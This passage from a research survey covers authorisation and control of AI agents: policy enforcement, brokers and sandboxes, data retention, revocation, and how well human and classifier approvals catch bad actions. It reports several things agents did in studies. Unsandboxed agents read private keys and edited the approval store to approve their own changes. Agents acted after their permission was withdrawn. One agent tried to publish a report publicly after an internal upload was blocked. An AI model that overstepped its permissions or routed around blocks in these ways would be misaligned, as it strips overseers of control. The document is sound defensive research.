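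Each website supplies an "agent sitemap", which translates these requests into actions such as "place order". A language model reads the user's task and a list of ready-made policies, and selects the ones the task needs. It reads no web pages at this stage, so text planted on a page cannot affect its choice. Once the user has confirmed the policies, the browser enforces them until the user changes them.

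In their main test, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. The user had asked it to comment on or upvote an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. Twelve scripts then attempted other actions, such as deleting a project or creating an access token, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. It made a series of page visits take between 7.25% and 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap.

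Every one of these attacks needed an action that the policy did not allow, so the test shows only that ceLLMate enforces its policies. An agent with permission to comment could still paste a secret into a comment. ceLLMate also does not cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. And it relies on websites to publish accurate sitemaps, which they do not do today. Meng and colleagues wrote the one for GitLab by hand, covering 51 functions. Where a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the user is no safer than without ceLLMate.

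### ZTAC

A correctly placed check can still approve the wrong object. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many attacks on coding agents to software that approves a name, such as a file path, before a later step uses that name to reach a different object. For example, a file called "config.txt" may be a link to a file of passwords, and a rule that protects the password file by name would let the agent open the link.

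Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), puts the agent in a sandbox that it can leave only through a program called the broker. The broker identifies the object a request would reach, applies the policy to that object, and confirms that it is still the same object when carrying out the request. If a person has to approve the request, the broker shows them the real file, not the name the agent used. The broker also confines any program it starts for the agent, using rules at least as strict as the agent's own.

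Commey scripted 74 attacks and ran them against several arrangements on a Mac.

| Arrangement | Succeeded | Held for a person to review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| ZTAC's broker, without the agent's own sandbox | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

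The last two rows show why a checkpoint needs something to close the other routes. The agent succeeded in all ten attacks that bypassed the broker when it ran without its own sandbox, and in none of them when it ran with one. Without the sandbox, it read a private key, opened its own network connections and edited the store of approvals to approve its own change.

The two attacks that defeated full ZTAC sent a secret key to a permitted web address, once encoded and once split into two halves. Commey says ZTAC is not meant to prevent such leaks. In reproductions of ten publicly disclosed incidents, ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

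Commey wrote both ZTAC and the attacks used to test it, so an outsider might find routes that the tests missed. While building and reviewing ZTAC, Commey found eight flaws in it, seven of which were confusions between a name and an object, the problem ZTAC is designed to prevent. The protection also limited the agent, which could complete 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows.

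ZTAC could make sure the sales agent attaches only the file someone approved, but it would not detect that the figures inside came from payroll. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, a 2026 benchmark, found that permissions for individual calls are similarly limited, because they cannot inspect sensitive content that an agent sends as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination.

### Seven requirements

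A company could combine these systems with the credentials, labels and approvals described earlier. To judge what such combinations still lack, Surapani and colleagues derived seven requirements from 89 sources, selected from about 180. They then rated three arrangements: MCP with OAuth inside one organisation, Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform, and two organisations whose agents work together over A2A.

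| Requirement | What it demands | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | A2A between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A verified chain links each action to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | The grant states the operations, resources, recipients and time allowed | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation | Authority never widens as agents pass it on | None | None | None |
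| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what permitted actions can add up to | None | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task and can be withdrawn | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Runtime enforcement | Software outside the model can stop each action | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit | Records resist tampering and lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

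None of the sources describes a deployment that meets all seven requirements across organisations. Surapani and colleagues found no documented implementation of the A2A arrangement, so they assembled it from what the protocol offers. They based the other two ratings on specifications and official documentation, without testing a running system. They acknowledge that solutions may exist that their sources do not cover.

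Despite the column of "None" ratings, two organisations working over A2A still have some protection, because each can verify the agent that contacts it and enforce its own rules. However, they have no shared way to pass on the limits of the task, so the receiving organisation cannot confirm that the authority it is asked to accept is as narrow as it should be.

### What permitted actions add up to

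Aggregation bounds are the least developed of the seven requirements. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms, including credentials, capability tokens, data labels and sandboxes, and rated none higher than "partial" on this requirement.

They compare the problem to one database researchers have long studied, in which someone learns something protected by combining answers that are each harmless. Suppose a manager may see each department's salary total but not individual salaries. The engineering total is 412,600 in March and 371,400 in April, and the only change is that one person left. The manager may see both totals, but the difference, 41,200, is that person's salary.

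Limits on quantities are easier to enforce. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item hands the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two. A shared record can prevent this by having each agent reserve part of the limit before it acts. The software must check what remains and make the reservation in a single step, so that two agents cannot both claim the last item.

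ceLLMate can apply a similar limit within one browser. A rule that allows purchases under $50 would let an agent buy two baskets at $49 each, so Meng and colleagues added a counter that can restrict it to one purchase.

Information has no comparable unit to count. Labels can record that an email depends on payroll data, but they do not measure what a reader could work out from the email. Surapani and colleagues mention query budgets, limits on what data can be used for, and human approval of sensitive conclusions as possible directions. A strict limit would also make agents less useful, because people use them partly to combine information from several sources.

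The payroll email is easier to handle than the general problem because the company has already identified the combination it forbids, payroll information and an outside recipient, and can enforce that rule with a label that stays on the data at every step. No mechanism in the review can limit combinations that nobody has thought to forbid. In both cases, the software needs a record that covers all the agents involved, and someone has to keep it.

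### Who should run the governing layer

If one operator runs the layer for every platform, it can keep one history of all the agents' actions, with one set of names for people and files. The operator could be the company itself, one of the platform makers or an outside provider. In each case, the layer remains the single target that Tallam warned about.

Separating enforcement from decisions only partly reduces this risk. In *Agentic-ZTA* (2026), gateways in each zone of a network intercept requests and forward them to one shared engine, which decides whether to allow them and issues an access token. An attacker who takes over the engine can grant access in every zone, while taking over a gateway gives influence over only one.

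The theft of tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat product for sales teams, shows the risk of an intermediary holding many customers' credentials. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the theft, reported that an attacker used the stolen OAuth tokens from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. The attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were valid.

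A governing layer does not have to hold the kind of credentials held by Drift, which was not such a layer. It can decide whether an action may proceed while each platform keeps its own tokens. Binding tokens to keys held by their rightful users would also help, provided a thief could not take the keys as well. Even with both measures, the layer's record of payroll figures would still be worth stealing.

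Defenders of a central operator can reply that scattered credentials are no safer. Surapani and colleagues cite studies showing that people frequently mishandle fixed keys. Bühler and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 MCP servers in which about 7% had security vulnerabilities, and exposed credentials were the most common type. A specialist operator may protect tokens better than hundreds of separate teams would, and it can cut off access quickly. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, whereas no single customer could have revoked the others' tokens.

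This is a good argument against leaving credentials in configuration files, but a weaker one for giving them all to one provider. Scattering credentials may not make theft rarer, but it limits how much one theft exposes. In the payroll example, the company could run its own layer across the three platforms. It would then have the complete history it needs, and a break-in would not expose other companies, though the layer would still not cover the customer's agents.

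### What federation would require

In a federation, each organisation would run its own layer and accept certain statements from the others, such as who an agent works for and what it may do. Federated sign-in already lets people use one organisation's systems with an account from another. This works because a person has a stable identity and signs in at a definite moment, and because the organisations have agreed in advance to trust each other. Agents, however, can create sub-agents and acquire tools mid-task, and the work may pass through organisations that have never dealt with each other.

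Surapani and colleagues set out four matters that organisations would have to settle:

- who may vouch for an agent, and when to believe an organisation with no previous relationship
- what the limits of a task mean in each organisation's systems
- who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm, and what evidence each party must keep
- how much each organisation must reveal about its staff and agents for another to make a decision

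They propose that every request between agents carry a verifiable identity, an intended recipient and only the authority the task needs. The receiving organisation would apply its own rules before accepting the work, and the organisations' records would have to be linkable afterwards. Standards exist for parts of this, but Surapani and colleagues found that nobody had combined them into a workable specification.

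Organisations may also have little reason to pay for checking chains of delegation. Those that run tools would bear much of the cost, while those whose staff delegate the work would get most of the benefit. Surapani and colleagues note that a similar split slowed the adoption of encrypted web connections and email authentication. Some of the organisations that need to cooperate may also be competitors.

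Suppose the company removes the page on staff costs from the budget report and sends the rest to the customer, on the condition that only the customer's staff may read it. In a federation, the condition would be attached to the report, and the customer's layer would stop an agent from forwarding the report to a supplier. The company could not inspect that layer, so it would need an audit, a contract or some other reason to believe that the customer enforces the condition.

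## What happens to retained data and withdrawn permissions

A customer that honours the condition on the budget report still has a copy of the report, perhaps for years. The agents that prepared it have also left copies of the payroll figures in several company systems, and deleting the original does not remove them. Similarly, an approval may remain in a queue or in an agent's plan after the head of finance withdraws it, and still lead to an email.

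### Where one salary total ends up

Take the engineering department's total, 412,600. Once the accounting agent has read it, copies may remain in at least five places:

- The model provider receives the total as part of the prompt and may log it.
- Outside tools receive whatever the agents send them. If the finance agent uses a charting service, that service has the total too.
- An agent's memory may contain a note such as "engineering costs about 0.41 million".
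- Derived documents, such as the budget report and any slides based on it, repeat the total or figures calculated from it.
- The audit trail may include the contents of each tool call.

If holder *i* receives the data at time *t*ᵢ and keeps it for a period *r*ᵢ, the last copy disappears at

*T* = maxᵢ (*t*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)

Suppose three outside services receive the total. The dates and periods are invented.

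| Holder | Receives the total | Keeps it for | Copy disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent's model provider | Day 0 | 0 days | Day 0 |
| Finance agent's model provider | Day 1 | 30 days | Day 31 |
| Charting service | Day 5 | 180 days | Day 185 |

The total remains stored until day 185, even though one provider keeps nothing. It would remain stored just as long if the finance agent's provider also kept nothing.

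Deletion helps only if it reaches the copy that would last longest. If *d*ᵢ is the time at which holder *i* deletes its copy early, the rule becomes

*T* = maxᵢ min(*t*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ, *d*ᵢ)

If the charting service deletes its copy of the total on day 20, the last copy disappears on day 31. If only the finance agent's provider deletes its copy that day, the total survives until day 185. The calculation also depends on a complete list of who holds copies. If the charting service passes its records to a backup firm on day 180, and that firm keeps them for another 180 days, the last copy disappears on day 360.

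The payroll total can stay in an agent's memory indefinitely, because a note may have no expiry date. Each time the agent loads the note into its context, it sends the figure to the model provider again, which starts a new retention period there. A search for "412,600" would miss a note containing a rounded figure, so the company needs a record of which notes came from payroll.

### What zero retention covers

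Companies that want fewer copies can ask a model provider for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or answers after responding. Anthropic's *API and data retention* and OpenAI's guide to its data controls set out the exceptions. The table gives the main ones as of November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The Fable and Mythos models from version 5 on require 30 days' retention unless Anthropic authorises otherwise | OpenAI may exclude models for particular customers, with advance written notice |
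| Outside tools reached through MCP | Zero retention does not cover Anthropic's MCP connector or the outside service | The outside service's own retention policy applies to what it receives |
| Agents hosted by the provider | Transcripts remain until the customer deletes them | Agent data remains until the customer deletes it |
| Flagged content | Anthropic may keep it for up to two years | OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review |

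Zero retention at OpenAI and Anthropic does not extend to outside tools. If the finance agent calls the charting service, that service keeps the total for as long as its own policy allows. The two companies treat their own copies of the data differently. OpenAI lists the interface through which agents call MCP servers as eligible for zero retention, while Anthropic applies its standard retention policy to data that passes through the MCP connector.

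Anthropic does not block the connector for customers with zero retention, so a developer can leave that arrangement by adding one tool, without seeing an error. Anthropic does reject requests that use the connector from organisations under its arrangement for US health data. Rejecting them is safer because an agent may choose its tools while it works, long after anyone has read the retention terms.

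Anthropic's memory tool is a more useful exception. It stores memories on the customer's own systems, so the customer decides how long to keep them and is responsible for deleting them. Providers may also take time to delete data. OpenAI removes data from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it through the Assistants interface, so *d*ᵢ is 30 days after the request.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a safety reason to keep some data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A provider that keeps nothing may miss the connection. Anthropic therefore requires 30-day logs for its most capable models, and expected customers to dislike this. OpenAI's alternative runs automated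 safety checks under zero retention, but the customer must set up storage that it controls. If that storage contains conversations, the customer has to account for it as another copy of the data.

### Slack's ban on stored copies

Some platforms restrict copying of the data they supply. Slack, the workplace chat service, lets outside apps search the messages and files a user is allowed to see, then pass the results to a language model. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids developers from storing or copying the results, or using them for training.

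Slack tightened its storage rules for new apps in May 2025 and for existing ones from 30 June, according to its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) describes a ban on persistent copies, archives, indexes and long-term stores, which many customers' other software had relied on. In October, Slack (2025) added wording on temporary caching and legally required storage. It also clarified that the section on its search interface applies only to third parties, so that section does not cover apps a company builds for itself.

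An agent that uses this interface still has to send the messages to a model. If the model's provider keeps prompts for 30 days, the company has to determine whether that log counts as a forbidden copy. Saving a summary of the messages in the agent's memory is harder to defend. Slack can cut off an app that breaks the rule, but it cannot see what the app has stored elsewhere, so the ban is a contractual restriction rather than a technical control.

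### Deleting data while keeping an audit trail

An investigator tracing how payroll figures reached a customer needs records of what each agent read and sent, but those records may contain data the company is supposed to delete.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. When an organisation erases data under this right, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An employee's salary is personal data, and although a large department's salary total usually is not, comparing two monthly totals can reveal the salary of someone who left in between.

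The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires providers and users of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs that those systems generate for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. An agent that compiles budgets probably isn't high-risk, but one that evaluates staff may be.

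The right to erasure does not apply to data that the law requires an organisation to keep, so these duties conflict less than they appear to. The harder case is a log that a company keeps for longer than the law requires because it might be useful. For example, Anthropic's interface for compliance teams stores transcripts of agent sessions on users' machines for six years unless the customer has set a different period. If a transcript contains someone's salary, the copy in the audit trail may determine *T*.

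The Spanish data protection authority published guidance on AI agents in February 2026. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, explains that the organisation responsible for the data must design and document how it flows, and that outside services make it harder to determine who is responsible. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) adds that introducing an agent will often change the processing enough to require a new assessment. In the payroll example, the company would need to list the charting service and the agents' memories before the work starts, and it needs the same list to calculate *T*.

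A company can reduce the conflict by logging which agent acted, on whose approval and with what result, but not the contents. Replacing a salary total below one million with its SHA-256 digest does not hide it, because a computer can hash every whole number in that range and find the match almost at once. A keyed function such as HMAC prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Once the company destroys the key, nobody can test a guess against the log, but an auditor can no longer match the entry to a payroll figure either.

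A governing layer that recognises payroll figures by comparing values needs to keep copies of those figures. If it deletes the copies, it can no longer catch the figures in a later email. Data labels can stay attached to the report as it moves, without a separate store of salary totals.

### Sharing a limit between agents

Permission records also need to cover more than one agent. If two agents are each allowed to buy one item but the task needs only one in total, a shared record of reservations prevents the second purchase.

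If the task's limit is *L*, the record accepts a request for *n* items only if

*used* + *reserved* + *n* ≤ *L*

and adds *n* to the reserved amount before it considers another request. With *L* = 1, agent A's request succeeds because 0 + 0 + 1 ≤ 1. Agent B's fails because 0 + 1 + 1 > 1. When A's purchase goes through, the item moves from reserved to used. If the shop confirms that the purchase failed, the record releases the reservation and B can try.

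### Retries after an unknown outcome

Suppose agent A sends its order and the connection times out. The shop may have completed the order without confirming it. If the record then released the reservation, agent B could buy a second item. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend keeping the request on record as possibly completed, together with the authorisation A sent it under, until the shop confirms what happened.

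Software usually makes retries safe by giving each operation an identifier that stays the same across attempts. A shop that receives the same identifier twice can then execute the order only once. Zhou and Zhang point out that agents undermine this method. After a timeout, an agent may make a new plan, split the order in two or switch to another tool. The new request no longer has the old identifier, so the shop treats it as a new order. The task's own record of reservations still works if every purchase has to go through it.

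*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that separately tracks whether it has authorised an action, whether the tool has carried it out, and whether the whole task is complete. Each authorisation produces a single-use certificate that counts towards a limit on calls. After the call, the software compares the tool, arguments and result with what it authorised, and the task advances only if the result is verified. An agent therefore cannot report the purchase as done merely because it had permission to make it. It still needs an authentic reply from the shop, which its own records cannot replace.

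### What revocation can still stop

Zhou and Zhang observe that the effect of revoking a permission depends on how far the operation has progressed. The table applies this to the payroll figures and the sales agent's email.

| Stage | What revocation can stop | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has read the payroll data | The read | Nothing has happened yet |
| An agent has stored the figures | Further reads | The stored copies, which need their own controls |
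| The email is waiting in the agent's queue | The email, if something checks the approval again before it leaves | The copy of the report in the queue |
| The mail service has accepted the email | The email, only if the mail service can cancel it | The request, which does not depend on the agent's credential any longer |
| The connection has timed out | A retry | The original email, which may have gone out |
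| The customer has the email | Nothing | The disclosure |

Users of Anthropic's Claude can revoke its access to an outside service at any time, which prevents later calls. Data Claude has already retrieved may still exist in Anthropic's logs, which record the parameters and responses of tool calls.

Revocation also has to cover permissions that agents already hold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a number to each state of an agent's authority, and calls these states epochs. Every authorised action carries the number of the epoch in which it was authorised. When the agent's authority changes, a new epoch starts, and the enforcement point rejects actions with the old number even if they come from a queue or a cached token. A change with no practical effect on the agent's authority does not start a new epoch, so it need not interrupt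 pending work.

Wang and colleagues use version numbers to cancel only the authority that a change affects. Each calculated value carries the version numbers of the facts it was based on, so when an airfare changes, a payment based on the old fare becomes unusable until the software recalculates it. This precision depends on all the dependencies being recorded correctly.

### Checking authority when an action takes effect

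An approval can stop being valid between the last check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, for three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did, for example because the screen left out some of a command's arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change that should have invalidated it, such as someone rewriting a script after a user had approved running it. The advisories show that the problem occurs in real products, but not how common it is, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

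Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, requires a complete justification at the moment an action takes effect. The approval must still be in force and cover exactly this action, the facts it relied on must still be true, any earlier steps must be complete, and the branch of work that produced the request must not have been cancelled. The service that carries out the action checks these conditions and performs the action in a single indivisible step.

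All the conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the head of finance approves version 7 of the budget report for one customer, and someone then edits the file. The head of finance approves version 8 but soon withdraws that approval, without thinking to withdraw the older one. A mail service that checked each condition separately would find a live approval (for version 7) and an approval that matched the current file (the withdrawn one for version 8), and would send a version that nobody currently approves. If *J* stands for an approval with its supporting facts and *s* for a condition, the correct rule is

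∃*J* ∀*s*: *J* satisfies *s*

whereas the faulty check tests only

∀*s* ∃*J*: *J* satisfies *s*

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that the correct rule prevents this mixture, provided the services that issue approvals are honest and give each approval a unique label. The mixture appeared only in cases constructed for the study, so it is less well documented than approvals that persist after a change.

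#### Do agents notice a withdrawal?

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would stop acting once their authorisation lapsed. Five models were given 18 tasks and told to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised action when the service did not itself check that the action was still authorised.

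| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests. The stronger models nearly always complied when they were notified that a permission had been withdrawn, so they understood the rule. Most of them did not reliably check for changes, and only GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool in nearly every run. Even an agent that always checked could miss a withdrawal made just after the check.

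In a separate test, agents were given the task of fixing software bugs and publishing the result, but the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live product before they reached that step. When the service checked only that the code had not changed, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published to the live product in all 12 runs. When it also checked the permission, they did so in none of 12 runs. In 11 of those 12, the agent moved on to a test site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested, so work could continue after a refusal.

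#### When approvals and actions belong to different services

A single indivisible check is simple when one service stores both the approval and the thing it controls. But in the payroll example, the company's approval service would store the approval and the mail service would send the email. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation for exactly one action. The reservation expires soon, and the mail service uses it up as it sends the email.

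The reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. Suppose the approval service issues a 60-second reservation at 14:04:40 and the head of finance withdraws the approval at 14:05:00. The email can still go out until 14:05:40. In general, if a reservation lasts for *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of the correct time, the action can happen no later than *τ* + 2*ε* after the reservation was issued. Stopping the action immediately on withdrawal would require a reservation that the approval service can cancel, or closer coordination between the two services.

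A shorter reservation narrows the gap but may expire before the action happens. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, when 16 workers shared one program on a desktop computer, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds. With a separate program for each worker on a cloud machine, 95.5% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. The extra software added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Reservations this short are therefore practical between nearby services, but the tests did not cover services in different regions or long outages.

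LangChain and OpenHands, two common toolkits for building agents, carry out an approved call without rechecking that the approval still holds. A company that uses them has to add the check, and the service that performs the action has to support it.

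## What the controls cost in useful work, and how well approvals work

An approval can be a mistake even if it is current, exact and impossible to forge. Asking for approval also takes time, and work stops if nobody answers. The case for restraining agents therefore depends on how much useful work they can still do and how well people or models decide the requests that rules don't settle.

A high block rate alone means little, because a control that blocks everything scores 100%. Many tests, including those of OpenAgentFlow, also report false blocks. But if a test's harmful and harmless cases differ in obvious ways, a control can do well on both measures and still fail to distinguish the payroll report from the same report with survey averages.

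### Testing forbidden and authorised uses together

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests controls on matched pairs of information uses. In each pair, policy forbids one use and allows a similar one that the task requires. In some pairs, the same scenario runs twice with opposite permissions. In others, a single run contains two similar values, and only one may be sent out.

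Let *D* be 1 if the forbidden use happens and 0 if it does not, and let *A* be 1 if the authorised use succeeds. The score for the pair is

*C* = (1 − *D*)*A*

A control that blocks everything scores 0 on every pair, and so does one that allows everything.

In one example, an agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234 and proposes sending it to the person who asked. A check that reads one message at a time never finds the complete code, but one that reads the messages together does and can look up whether this person may have it.

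Zhang and colleagues compared these two kinds of check on 480 proposals that policy forbade and 480 that it allowed. Checking messages separately let 413 of the forbidden actions through, while checking them together let none through. Both methods let 459 of the authorised actions succeed, so checking messages together did not reduce useful work. The researchers constructed the fragments for the test, so the result does not measure how often agents assemble secrets in ordinary work.

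Their system, FlowReview, works in three steps:

1. It identifies the protected value or record that the agents' combined messages reveal.
2. It applies the policy to that particular object, the proposed operation and the recipient, and selects the authorised action. A language model can make this selection.
3. Ordinary code checks the selected action against the policy again, and nothing else can carry it out.

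The table shows what each addition achieved when a run contained one forbidden value and one similar authorised value. Attackers had up to 24 attempts to get the forbidden value out. The ranges cover two kinds of attack, with 576 runs each.

| Control | Forbidden value withheld | Both outcomes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Review by type of content | 88–89% | 0% |
| Review that knows each value's permission | 97–98% | 97% |
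| The same review, with code that removes the forbidden value | 100% | 99–100% |

Reviewing by type had respectable results in every column except the last. It never allowed the authorised use while also blocking the unauthorised one, because it recognised both values as sensitive but could not tell which one could be sent out.

The perfect score for withholding the forbidden value covers only exact copies of it. FlowReview also needs to identify which fragments belong together. When 15 of 16 agents each held part of a record, it failed to do this in 19 of 168 runs, and the forbidden action went through in all 19. Blocking every unclear case would have stopped those leaks, but it could also have stopped authorised work.

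Some work is lost because the model fails at a task it is permitted to do. In 40 authorised runs, a language model joining the fragments delivered the right result 14 times, while ordinary code given the same fragments delivered it every time. Neither leaked anything in the matching forbidden runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FlowReview's controls on 24 pairs of tool-use runs based on AgentDojo. The agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.5, were instructed to attempt both the user's task and a planted action. The planted action went through in 21 runs without the controls and in none with them. With the controls, completed tasks rose from 9 to 21, partly because the benchmark fails any run with unwanted side effects. One agent, for example, created the right calendar event but also forwarded a private email. The number of runs with the exact tool call the task required stayed at five,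 so the controls did not make the agent better at the user's tasks. In an exploratory comparison with a Qwen model, the controls again blocked the planted actions but lowered task completion.

### Choosing a plan that needs less authority

An agent can avoid some requests by choosing a different plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that must write a report from approved records. It could process them locally, or fetch a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Both plans may produce a good enough report, but the hosted one also discloses data to another organisation. Removing unnecessary permissions from the hosted plan would not show that the disclosure was avoidable, because that plan may need every permission it has.

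Let Π*_q*(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* to at least quality *q*, *A*(*π*) the permissions that plan *π* needs, and *G* the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

*π* ∈ Π*_q*(*g*) such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

If several plans qualify, the agent can weigh how much each one exposes, what it costs and how much effort it requires from the user. If none qualifies, the agent can request a specific addition to the grant, offer a more limited result or ask the user what they want.

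In the payroll example, attaching the budget report requires permission to disclose staff costs. Using a published survey to explain the price rise requires only the customer's record and permission to send a text reply. If that explanation is good enough, the head of finance doesn't receive an approval request.

Zhou and Zhang do not test this idea, and it has two practical difficulties. An agent may have to read some data before it knows which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. Plans can also be hard to rank, for instance when one needs sensitive local files and another sends less sensitive data to an outsider.

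Changing plans after a refusal is riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, quotes one whose agent kept trying other approaches after several refusals. The practitioner could not tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the second attempt. A new plan must therefore also meet the condition, and a refusal should make clear whether it covers only one method or any way of reaching the same result.

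### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives a rate of 93%, and the company's August figures give 97%. Most of these commands were probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes the work as a whole.

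Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports involved both). Because the study covered only failures, it does not show how often approval works.

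Three experiments measured whether people stop bad requests.

| Study and arrangement | Bad actions in the test | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1,053 paid testers using ordinary prompts | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues: 20 volunteers using ordinary prompts | 6 of 12 requests | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: 20 volunteers shown the combined effect | 6 of 12 requests | 75.8% |
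| Yan: 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Yan: 44 people, with a model allowing some actions | 7 of 18 actions | 53.9% |
| Yan: 35 people who first wrote standing rules | 7 of 18 actions | 39.6% |

Anthropic's testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. However, they may have taken less care than they would with their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to support making automatic approval the default.

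Hossain and colleagues tested how the contents of a request affect whether people approve it. Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw only a short description of the next action. Adding the exact arguments lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log lowered it to 32.5%. A summary of the combined effect, built from the same facts as the log, brought it to 24.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving volunteers more information. The summary's contribution is uncertain because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero.

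Volunteers with the summary also approved fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% compared with 91.7% for those with ordinary prompts, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. The summary did no better than the log for violations that, like the payroll email, depended on several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with either one.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people outside the software industry who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group first wrote rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed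 most decisions. When asked about actions outside the task, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about every action. Perhaps having written a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison is imperfect because Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended.

The requests in these studies were not equally serious. A tester who misses a destructive command makes a worse mistake than someone who lets an assistant phone the airport, which nearly everyone in Yan's study allowed. The testers' low score probably isn't explained just by how rarely they met a bad request. In Yan's arrangement with a model, seven of the ten requests that reached people were outside the task, and people still approved almost half of those seven.

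### Models that approve in a person's place

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer models that answer many approval requests. Anthropic's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, because either could mislead it. OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as changing the reviewer without granting more permissions.

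Both companies report low rates of interruption. In March, Anthropic found that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers faced.

When bad actions are rare, even a small false-block rate can mean that most blocked calls are harmless. If 10 of 10,000 calls were bad, the classifier would stop about eight of them and about 40 harmless calls, based on the error rates from March. Anthropic limits the disruption by letting the agent try another approach, and involves the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

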